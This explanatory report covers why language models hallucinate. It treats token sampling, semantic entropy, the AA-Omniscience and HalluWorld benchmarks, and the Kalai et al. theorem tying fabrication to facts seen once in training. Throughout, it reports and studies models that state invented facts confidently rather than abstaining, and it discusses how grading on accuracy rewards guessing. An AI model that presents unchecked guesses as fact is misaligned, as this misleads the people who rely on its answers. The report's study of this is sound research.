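# Why large language models hallucinate and confabulate while performing well on hard tasks

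## Hallucination, confabulation and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a description of a court case that never existed. Hallucinations are puzzling because they come from systems that also do hard tasks well. A model can prove a difficult theorem or repair a large program and then, when a user asks for the title of an obscure person's dissertation, give a made-up title in the same even tone. A mathematician of that ability would look up the title or admit to not knowing it.

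### From a prompt to an answer

Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is often three or four characters long (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

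One question in the same paper is "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug, and the correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant form of a protein. Suppose the model has already produced "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12" and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "C", 0.3 to "D" and the remaining 0.1 to other letters. (These probabilities are made up, but the example of a model split between C and D comes from the paper.) The sampler draws "C" in about six runs out of ten, which makes the sentence true. In about three, it draws "D", which names a different mutation and makes the sentence false. Both sentences are equally fluent, and the printed text doesn't show that "C" had a probability of 0.6 rather than 0.99.

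The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Developers can also lower a setting called temperature, which makes the model pick the most likely tokens more often. In this example, a low temperature would make the model answer "C" nearly every time, but if the model had given "D" a probability of 0.6, it would answer with that wrong letter just as often.

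The most likely continuation is often true. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, points out that "The capital of France is Paris" occurs far more often in the training text than "The capital of France is Berlin", so a model that follows the text will complete the sentence correctly.

### Pretraining and post-training

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token at each position in a very large body of text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, had 175 billion parameters (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024, *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*). No separate step marks sentences as true or false, although much of what helps predict text is also true of the world. Researchers disagree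 about how much fabrication next-token prediction explains by itself.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If given a question, it may continue with four more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant using example answers, human preferences between answers, or automatic rewards. Pantsar and Fabry infer three aims for this stage: coherent language, factual accuracy, and avoiding harmful output. Accuracy is probably the hardest of these for a human rater to judge, because a garbled sentence is obvious on reading but a wrong date has to be checked.

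Some post-training produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Automatic rewards work well for mathematics and programming because a program can compare a final number with the known result or run code against tests. The same method works for questions about people's birthdays only if someone has already compiled the correct dates.

A model abstains when it declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". It is well calibrated when its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true. Good calibration does not prevent hallucination. If a perfectly calibrated model states answers to which it gives a 60% probability, about 40% of those answers will be wrong. To avoid stating false answers as fact, it would have to abstain or hedge.

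### What counts as a hallucination

Machine-learning researchers first used "hallucination" to mean filling in details that have no basis in the input. Farquhar and colleagues note that this was sometimes a deliberate strategy and sometimes a reliability problem. For language models, a common definition is content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The term has since come to include false statements about the world, whether or not the user supplied a source.

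Contradicting the prompt and contradicting facts about the world are separate failures. If a user pastes in a contract with a notice period of 30 days and the summary gives 60, the contract is enough to show the error. If a user asks for a scientist's year of birth and gets the wrong year, checking the answer requires an outside source. An answer can also fail in one way but not the other. If a pasted memo names Berlin as the capital of France, a summary that repeats this is faithful to the memo but false. Silently changing it to "Paris" would make the summary true but unfaithful. A model's error rate on a summarisation test is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on a quiz without documents.

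Researchers still use the term broadly. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, include failures to follow instructions and reason correctly as well as factual fabrication. This report defines it more narrowly, as a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. This definition also excludes fiction. Fisher ties the question of truth to "fact-seeking prompts", and by that standard a model asked for a fairy tale makes no mistake when it invents a king.

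A hallucination is also not usually a bug in the ordinary sense. Pantsar and Fabry argue that faulty hardware or broken code is an unlikely cause, since the software runs as its designers intended and is designed to give correct responses to most prompts. The Sotorasib example fits this, because the same routine prints "C" on one run and "D" on the next.

### Confabulation and semantic entropy

In medicine, confabulation means producing false memories or explanations without intending to deceive. Clinicians see it in dementia, in Korsakoff's syndrome (a memory disorder that typically follows years of heavy drinking), and in some patients who deny an obvious disability, including blind people who insist that they can see. Patients generally believe what they say and may stick to it when challenged. Pantsar and Fabry add that psychologists report confabulation in people without any diagnosis,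 including young children and volunteers in experiments on decision-making.

Farquhar and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, define confabulations as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model's answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning, falsehoods that training has rewarded, and errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained a common misconception. They draw these distinctions because the errors look alike but have different causes, and using one label for all of them makes it harder to see what needs fixing.

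They devised a measure called semantic entropy to detect confabulation. Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out probability is. It is zero when all the probability is on one outcome and grows as the probability spreads over many. The procedure has three steps.

1. Put the same question to the model several times (ten in the main experiments) and change only the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each logically implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model, GPT-3.5 in the main set-up, makes this judgement.
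3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get P(c), then compute the entropy over groups, −Σ P(c) ln P(c). Where a developer does not disclose probabilities, the share of answers in each group serves instead.

Grouping answers by meaning matters because the same fact can be worded in many ways. If three runs give "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", counting each wording as a separate answer gives three equally likely outcomes and an entropy of ln 3, about 1.10, as if the model were guessing. Counting by meaning gives one group and an entropy of zero. When the researchers asked Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat about the function of a protein called STARD10, three runs gave three incompatible functions, so the entropy is about 1.10 by either count. For Sotorasib, ten runs that split into groups of six, three and one would give an entropy of about 0.90.

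The team tested the method on six open models and five question sets, which ranged from trivia to life sciences and school arithmetic. They scored it by the probability that a randomly picked correct answer receives higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for a method that asks the model to judge whether its own answer is true. The researchers infer that confabulation, in their narrow sense, is a principal kind of error. That may hold for their set-up, but they withheld the reference passages that accompany some of the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when given the passages. The models also date from 2023, and none is a reasoning model.

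Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, so it cannot detect an error that the model repeats consistently. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times scores zero, just like a model that is right ten times. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* (2026) extends the point to explanations, which can be statistically confident and still invalid. The method can also make mistakes when it groups answers by meaning. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 Chat gave "1998" on one run and "1 October 1998" on others, and the method raised a false alarm because it put the year and the full date into separate groups. Li and Du object that the result depends on the order in which the procedure compares answers, and that paraphrases often overlap in meaning without being equivalent. They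 let an answer belong to several groups to varying degrees.

### The dispute over the words

"Hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" each suggest a different cause, and part of the argument about vocabulary is really an argument about causes.

"Hallucination" suggests perceiving something that isn't there, but Pantsar and Fabry argue that there is no evidence that chatbots have perceptual experience. They add that producing a sentence is a kind of action, so even a loose comparison with perception describes the wrong process.

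The journalist Benj Edwards made a similar complaint in *Ars Technica* in 2023. He proposed "confabulation" because a language model perceives nothing and, in the passage that Pantsar and Fabry quote, "there's a creative gap-filling principle at work". The word suggests that the model fills in a missing fact with something plausible, and that the remedy is to supply the fact or get the model to leave the gap open. Pantsar and Fabry reject this word too. They argue that a person who confabulates in the memory sense seems to remember an episode from their own past, and a chatbot has no such past. Human confabulation also helps people make sense of themselves, and they see no evidence of anything similar in a chatbot. These objections to the clinical comparison are fair, but they apply much less to the technical definition, which makes no claim about memory. Anyone can test for arbitrary answers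 by asking the same question ten times.

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater (2024) prefer the term "bullshit", in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care what is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which does not, and they hold that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. Their Scientific American article, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, applies the label to true outputs as well. On this view, the same process produces both the correct name of a capital city and a fake citation, so hallucinations are not caused by a malfunction.

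Fisher accepts the resemblance but doubts the wording. Indifference is ordinarily a state of mind, and something without a mind may not be able to say anything at all. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. Under her definition, which doesn't require a mind, a system bullshits when it answers a fact-seeking prompt with factual content it hasn't first assessed for truth. She argues that models can do this but don't have to. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave her a detailed story about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In November, the identical prompt produced a reply that no such incident was on record. Fisher suspects that the system had begun to check its output, but two conversations are weak evidence for that, because an unchanged model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

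Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, calls the bullshit critique incoherent in its broader aims and considers Fisher's reply incomplete. He also argues that the rhetoric harms education by undermining emerging strategies for reducing the harms of these tools.

Semantic entropy bears on this dispute but does not settle it. If repeated answers vary more when the model is wrong, then the model's probabilities carry information about its reliability, and a developer can use that information to make the model abstain. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that a process with no concern for truth would show the same pattern, because the training text covers some subjects less thoroughly than others. That reply seems right, but it means that calling a model "indifferent" to truth does little to settle what the model can signal. Pantsar and Fabry would drop all three metaphors.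 Probably little would be lost, but "hallucination" is the established name, and it works well enough as a label for a kind of output as long as readers don't take it to imply that models perceive things.

### Accuracy, error rate and the missing denominator

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, the error rate is the share it answers wrongly, and the abstention rate is the share it declines to answer. When every response falls into one of these classes, the three rates add up to 100%. "Hallucination rate" has no fixed meaning. On a hypothetical quiz of 100 questions, model A gets 40 right and 30 wrong and abstains on 30, while model B gets 60 right and 32 wrong and abstains on 8.

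| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Error rate (wrong answers ÷ all questions) | 30% | 32% |
| Abstention rate | 30% | 8% |
| Wrong answers ÷ questions answered | 43% | 35% |
| Wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 50% | 80% |

Any of the three figures that count wrong answers could reasonably be called a "hallucination rate". The models are nearly level when wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions. B looks better when they are counted as a share of the questions answered, which is the relevant figure for a reader deciding how far to trust an answer the model has given. B looks far worse when they are counted as a share of the questions the model failed to get right, because it almost never abstains when it lacks the correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues report a related measure called "rejection accuracy", which is the share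 of correct answers among the questions that remain after a filter has rejected the most uncertain ones. It can rise while the system answers fewer questions.

For longer texts, the hallucination rate also depends on whether one counts false claims or documents containing at least one false claim. The same team had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims, about seven per biography. If 10% of the claims in such biographies were false and the errors were independent, about 52% of the biographies (1 − 0.9⁷) would contain at least one false claim.

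## Models that lead knowledge tests and still invent answers

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best model of July 2025 scored about 5% on an earlier version of that tier. In early September, Astra also had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall, but the published figures imply that it answered between 6% and 21% of the questions falsely, although it was instructed to answer only if it was confident. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model on the newest edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 68% of the questions right and about 22% wrong.

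### What the test asks and how it scores answers

The original question set in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program that uses a language model drafts the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or drops the bad ones. One draft asked which case had dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. This was too vague, so the program revised it to ask for the Privy Council case from 2020. The program dropped a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because the answer depended on one particular document.

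The team also tested the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult, so the error rates are probably higher than users would see with everyday questions. Outdated training data explains few of the errors, since fewer than 2% of the questions first became answerable in 2025.

Models get no documents and no search tool, and the prompt says it is better to abstain than to give a wrong answer. Another language model grades the replies. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0 million Btu per short ton" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as no attempt.

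For c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers and a abstentions, the two main measures are:

- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. A model that answers every question and gets half of them right scores 0, and so does a model that declines every question. A score of 0 would have placed fourth among the 36 models in the first round of tests. If the index measured only accuracy, declining would never improve a model's expected score over guessing, because even a blind guess is sometimes right.

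The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Because correct answers are left out of the denominator, even a very good model can have a very high rate. A model that answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and the last one wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

### GPT-5.5 on a thousand questions

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that it led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten tests, by three points. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a score of 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which sets multi-step tasks at a computer's command line. GPT-5.5 also had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience at the time, 57%, but its hallucination rate was 86%.

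On 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 57% means 570 right answers. The model answered 86% of the other 430 wrongly, or about 370, and gave partial answers or abstained on the remaining 60 or so. Subtracting the 37% wrong from the 57% right gives 20, which matches the model's index score on the April leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

The 86% is a share of the questions GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly, but it is easily mistaken for the share of the model's answers that are false. If all 60 of the remaining questions were abstentions, the model answered 940 questions and got about 39% of them wrong, which is still a lot for a model told to abstain when unsure. The same mistake appears in news coverage. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that "Grok 4.2" hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions. The leaderboard gives 22% for one version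 of xAI's Grok 4.20, but as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly.

A misconception that the model repeats on every run gets the same grade on this test as a wrong figure that changes each time, though only the changing figure is a confabulation in Farquhar and colleagues' narrow sense. Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times on a sample of models and found that the index hardly moved. This makes the totals trustworthy, but individual wrong answers could still have changed between runs.

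### Similar accuracy, different abstention

Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they answer wrongly. The table shows several results on the original question set as counts per 1,000 questions. The counts are approximate and are calculated from the published accuracy, index and hallucination rate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ not right) |
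|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 390 | 495 | 115 | 81% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 390 | 390 | 220 | 64% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 570 | 370 | 60 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, spring 2026 | 550 | 225 | 225 | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash before its July 2026 update | 370 | 600 | 30 | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash after the update | 370 | 530 | 100 | 84% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gave about a hundred more wrong answers per thousand questions. Artificial Analysis lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 55% accuracy. GPT-5.5 gave 20 more right answers per thousand than Gemini, but also 145 more wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* records that the company replaced the grading model twice during 2026, so comparisons are safest within each pair.

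The two DeepSeek rows are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the model stayed at 284 billion parameters and 37% accuracy after the July update, while its hallucination rate fell by 11 percentage points. For every thousand questions, about 70 wrong answers became partial answers or abstentions.

Random abstention would probably not produce that result. Before the update, about 38% of the model's answers were right. Removing 70 wrong answers at random would have meant withholding about 113 answers, including some 43 right ones, and accuracy would have dropped to roughly 33%. It stayed at 37%, so the model seems to have withheld mostly wrong answers. That fits the earlier finding on semantic entropy that a model's own outputs carry information about which answers are unreliable. The totals can't rule out that the update also taught the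 model some new facts, which made up for correct guesses it no longer made.

By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that an earlier DeepSeek release, V4 Pro, scored 11 points higher on the index than its predecessor V3.2, mainly because of its greater knowledge. But its hallucination rate had risen to 94%, meaning that it almost always gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one.

### Capability and the tendency to guess

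Jackson and colleagues concluded that overall intelligence, measured by a battery of other tests, does not reliably predict strong factual recall or a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on the battery but poorly on the Omniscience Index. Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model that trailed on general tasks, scored higher on the Omniscience Index than Kimi K2 Thinking. The battery did not include AA-Omniscience, but the Intelligence Index has included it since January 2026, so later comparisons between the Intelligence Index and the Omniscience Index partly compare the test with itself.

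Greater knowledge limits how often a model can fabricate, because a model that gets 68% of the questions right can be wrong on at most 32%. How the model handles the questions it can't answer varies more freely.

The leading models have become more accurate over time, but their hallucination rate has also risen. In the 2025 tests, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index, 4.8, with 36% of its answers right and about 31% wrong. By September 2026, on the original question set, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43, with 67% right and about 24% wrong. The hallucination rate still rose from about 49% to about 73%, because Fable abstained on fewer of the questions that it couldn't answer. Neither accuracy nor the hallucination rate is enough to judge factual reliability, since accuracy doesn't show how many answers were false, and the hallucination rate rose even though false answers became less common.

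Part of that rise could be because Fable misses fewer and presumably harder questions than Claude 4.1 Opus did, and these may include more cases where a wrong answer looks convincing. Each model's hallucination rate is based only on the questions that model misses, so it is an imperfect measure of a general tendency to guess.

Small models can have low hallucination rates. In the 2025 tests, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%. It was wrong on about 22% of all questions, less than half of GPT-5's share. The lowest rate on the September 2026 leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which, judging by its name, has about a billion parameters. A model of that size can't store many obscure facts, so it must have avoided wrong answers by declining nearly every question, which makes it of little use for answering them.

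### The figures from late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. The formula for the hallucination rate stayed the same, but the company warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Removing a question that a model always got right lowers its accuracy but doesn't change its hallucination rate, because that rate excludes correct answers. The new and corrected questions could raise or lower the hallucination rate.

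Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on version 1.1, with a net score (the new name for the index) of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Those figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 4% to 5% wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the other 37%. Fable 5.1 got more questions right (68%) but also more wrong (22%), for a net score of 46.

Carbon ranks higher because the score subtracts a full point for each error. The two models would tie if the penalty for a wrong answer were slightly more than half the credit for a right one. Errors may matter less than that to someone who can check an answer in a few seconds, which would make Fable the better choice. Someone who copies answers into a legal brief without checking would be better off with Carbon, or with a model that abstains even more.

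Voss gives a much lower rate for Carbon, 4.2% as of 7 November, and calls it the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis lists 4% for a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, and 11% for Carbon. Argon isn't among the top three net scores, so it can't have answered much more than 48% of the questions correctly. If it answered at least 45% correctly, it would fit Voss's description. The article probably gives Argon's figure for Carbon by mistake, though a change to the leaderboard in early November could also explain the difference.

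GPT-6 Astra's range at the start of this section comes from similar arithmetic on the September leaderboard. Its index was 44, so its correct answers outnumbered its wrong ones by 44 percentage points. It was not among the three most accurate entries, which all scored 65% or more, so it answered at most about 21% of all questions wrongly. It was also not among the three entries with the lowest hallucination rates, all 13% or below, so it answered at least 6% wrongly. Even at 6%, Astra would give several hundred wrong answers over 6,000 questions, although it can solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems.

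### The jagged frontier

The idea that a language model can do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard is older than these models. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues named it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). They ran an experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants, some of whom could use OpenAI's GPT-4. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results. On a business problem that the researchers designed to lie outside those abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants without it.

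The frontier of model ability is "jagged" because the difficulty of a task for people is a poor predictor of whether a model can do it. People expect a colleague who can do advanced mathematics to know when they have forgotten a date, because those abilities tend to occur together in people. When a language model answers a hard question well, that is weaker evidence that its next answer will be good. The metaphor describes this unevenness but doesn't explain it. To explain it, researchers have to vary one demand at a time.

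### HalluWorld

In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) built small worlds in which a program tracks every fact. Each world has a complete true state, a rule for how much of it the model sees, and a policy for which source to trust when sources conflict. For example, if a sign in the world contradicts what the model has already observed, the policy is to trust the observation. A hallucination is any claim that is false in that world, so the program can detect it without a human judge.

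There are three kinds of world:

- Gridworlds are simple game maps with rooms, doors and objects, and sometimes fire, floods or pressure plates. They have 839 questions.
- Chess positions come from real puzzles, with 14 further random legal moves by default so that the model can't rely on familiar openings. They have 350 questions.
- Terminal tasks use long records of a software agent at work on a Linux computer. They have 529 questions.

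Perceptual questions are about something visible in the current text. Memory questions require tracking changes over several observations. Causal questions are about what would happen next, such as the result of stepping on a pressure plate. Uncertainty questions, which are absent from the chess worlds, test whether the model can detect that the evidence is insufficient. Other questions combine several of these demands.

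In the gridworlds, GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall rate, with 5.0% of all answers wrong. (The denominator here is every question, unlike in AA-Omniscience.) The average hides large differences:

| Model | Perceptual | Memory | Causal | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% | 5.9% | 25.3% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 20.1% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 1.7% | 3.8% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
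| GPT-4o-mini | 34.9% | 39.0% | 30.9% | 5.1% |

GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, misread the visible scene about a third of the time, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. On causal questions, they differed by less than six points. Liu and colleagues report that in all three kinds of world, the best models generally make few errors in direct observation but still struggle to track a state over many steps and to simulate consequences. Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help. It cut Opus 4.6's perceptual errors by about half but raised its causal errors by five points.

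Some of these causal errors may come from relying on false information rather than from failing to simulate events. Some of the harder causal levels contain notice-boards with false information, and the researchers found that models tended to follow these over their own observations. A model that relies on a false sign about a flood will predict the wrong outcome even if it can simulate floods perfectly. Error rates also differed greatly between prompt formats. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 1.1% of questions when it got a structured list of objects and on 21.3% when the prompt combined a list and a map with earlier observations. The combined format tests memory as well as layout, so presentation alone can't explain its higher error rate.

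HalluWorld defines hallucination broadly enough to include working out the wrong result of a chess move. Most people would call that a reasoning mistake, and Farquhar and colleagues would exclude systematic mistakes of that kind from confabulation. Under this definition, a model that gets better at simulation automatically hallucinates less, so HalluWorld can't separate fabrication from capability the way AA-Omniscience partly does. The terminal questions were also selected to be hard, so their error rates don't estimate how often agents go wrong in normal work.

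Both benchmarks tested GPT-5.5, with very different results. In the gridworlds, it made almost no errors on uncertainty questions, which include questions about rooms it hasn't seen, so it can answer "can't determine" when that is correct. On AA-Omniscience, however, it gave a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it didn't get right. One plausible reason is that a gridworld prompt contains the evidence that a room is unseen, while nothing in a question about the name of a 2020 court case indicates whether the model learned that name in training. The terminal results fit this explanation only loosely, because Liu and colleagues found that models struggled to know when to abstain even though the evidence was in the prompt, among tens of thousands of characters of output.

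## A stranger's birthday and a country's capital: facts seen once and facts seen often

A question about a stranger's birthday gives a model no clue to whether the date was in its training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai, the paper's first author, was born in autumn. Because the date also changed each time, these answers are confabulations even in Farquhar and colleagues' narrow sense.

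Language models seldom make this kind of mistake about the capital of France. Kalai and his co-authors, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace the difference to pretraining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), which revises their earlier argument, argues that a well-trained base model will make up facts of the kind that appear only once in its training data, even if every sentence in that data was true.

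Grammar is easy to learn because the same rules recur in millions of sentences, so a model can apply them to a sentence it has never seen. No rule links France to Paris, but the training text repeats the fact so often that a model can memorise it. A stranger's birthday follows no rule either, and the text may mention it once or not at all.

### The "Is it valid?" problem

The proof shows that a model makes errors if it matches the overall distribution of its training text and some of the facts are unlearnable. It can't show that every possible model makes errors, because one that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only repeats random sentences from error-free training text.

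The simplest version has no prompts. It uses a finite set of plausible statements, each of which belongs to either the valid statements V or the errors E. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives no probability to E. The model has its own distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.

Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with judging them. In their "Is it valid?" problem, half of the test statements come from the distribution p and are valid. The other half are errors picked at random from E, each equally likely. Any language model can act as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of test statements that it judges wrongly. Theorem 1 links the two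 rates:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. δ measures miscalibration. If T is the set of statements above the threshold, δ is the difference between the probability the model gives to T and its probability in the training distribution.

For example, suppose the training distribution covers the birthdays of 1,000 people equally, but the training sample contains only 800 of them. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. The model gives each birthday in the sample a probability of 1/1,000. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads 1/1,000 evenly over 365 dates, which gives each date 1/365,000. That is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so every date for those people is classified as an error, including the correct one. Valid statements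 make up half of the test, and a fifth of them are misclassified, so the misclassification rate is 10%. The model and the training distribution both give the 800 birthdays in the sample a total probability of 80%, so δ is zero.

Theorem 1 then implies that the model must state a false birthday at least 19.7% of the time (20% minus about 0.3%). The actual rate is 19.9%, because one guess in 365 is right by chance.

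### Why the theorem holds

The proof splits the statements at the threshold. Above it, the judge goes wrong only by accepting errors. Each accepted error has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model gives it a probability of more than 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's misclassification rate.

Below the threshold, the judge's only mistakes are valid statements that it rejects. Let q be their share of the training distribution (20% in the birthday example). They make up q/2 of the test, so twice their contribution to the misclassification rate is q. The model gives everything below the threshold a total probability within δ of q. Valid statements can get very little of this, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least q − δ − |V|/|E|, must go to errors. Adding the parts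 above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

The bound allows a model to make no errors if δ is large enough. Suppose the model in the example only repeats the 800 birthdays it knows. It never makes an error, but it gives those birthdays a total probability of 100%, while the training distribution gives them 80%. δ is then 20%, and the bound falls below zero.

Pretraining works against this escape. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln p̂(x) over text drawn from p, so it is high when the model gives a low probability to text that actually occurs. A model that repeats only known birthdays gives the other 200 a probability of zero, which makes its loss infinite. The same pressure acts on less extreme models. Multiply the probability of every statement in T by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The loss becomes

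L(s) = L(1) − p(T) ln s + ln(1 − p̂(T) + s p̂(T))

and its slope at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T), which is δ apart from the sign. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. A model that is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ.

A small δ is a weak requirement. A model that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero, even though nearly everything it produces is false. Because δ compares the model's output with the training text, a model that outputs "I don't know" much more often than the phrase appears in that text will be miscalibrated in this sense, even if its stated confidence in each answer is exactly right.

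The evidence that real base models are calibrated is indirect. The 2025 preprint reproduces OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which show that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala (2024) show the same plots in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but point out that their theory needs calibration of freely written text, which differs from calibration on a multiple-choice test.

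People often use "next-token prediction" to mean two different things. One is writing a text piece by piece, which might lead a model to start a sentence it can't truthfully finish, such as "Adam Kalai was born on". The other is fitting the distribution of the training text, and the theorem depends only on this. Any distribution over whole documents can also be expressed as a series of next-token probabilities, so a system that produced each document at once would face the same bound. Kalai and Vempala accept that writing token by token may cause further errors because a transformer, the usual type of language model, can do only limited computation.

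### The singleton rate

To turn Theorem 1 into a prediction, one needs to know how many facts are missing from the training text. One can estimate this from the text itself, using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, with 800 mentions about 100 celebrities and the other 200 about people who appear only once. If someone deletes one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the text's only record of that person. The next mention should therefore have about a 20% chance of being about someone the text has not covered. This is the Good–Turing estimate, the number of facts that occur exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

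Kalai and colleagues call the same quantity the singleton rate when the observations are training examples, and they don't count abstentions as singletons. In their summary, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. In the example, two-thirds of the people (200 out of 300) appear once, but the singleton rate is 20% because the denominator is the number of mentions. Under the theory, a model with a good memory could still know all 200 of those birthdays, since they are in the text. They matter because their number indicates how many other birthdays are missing from the text.

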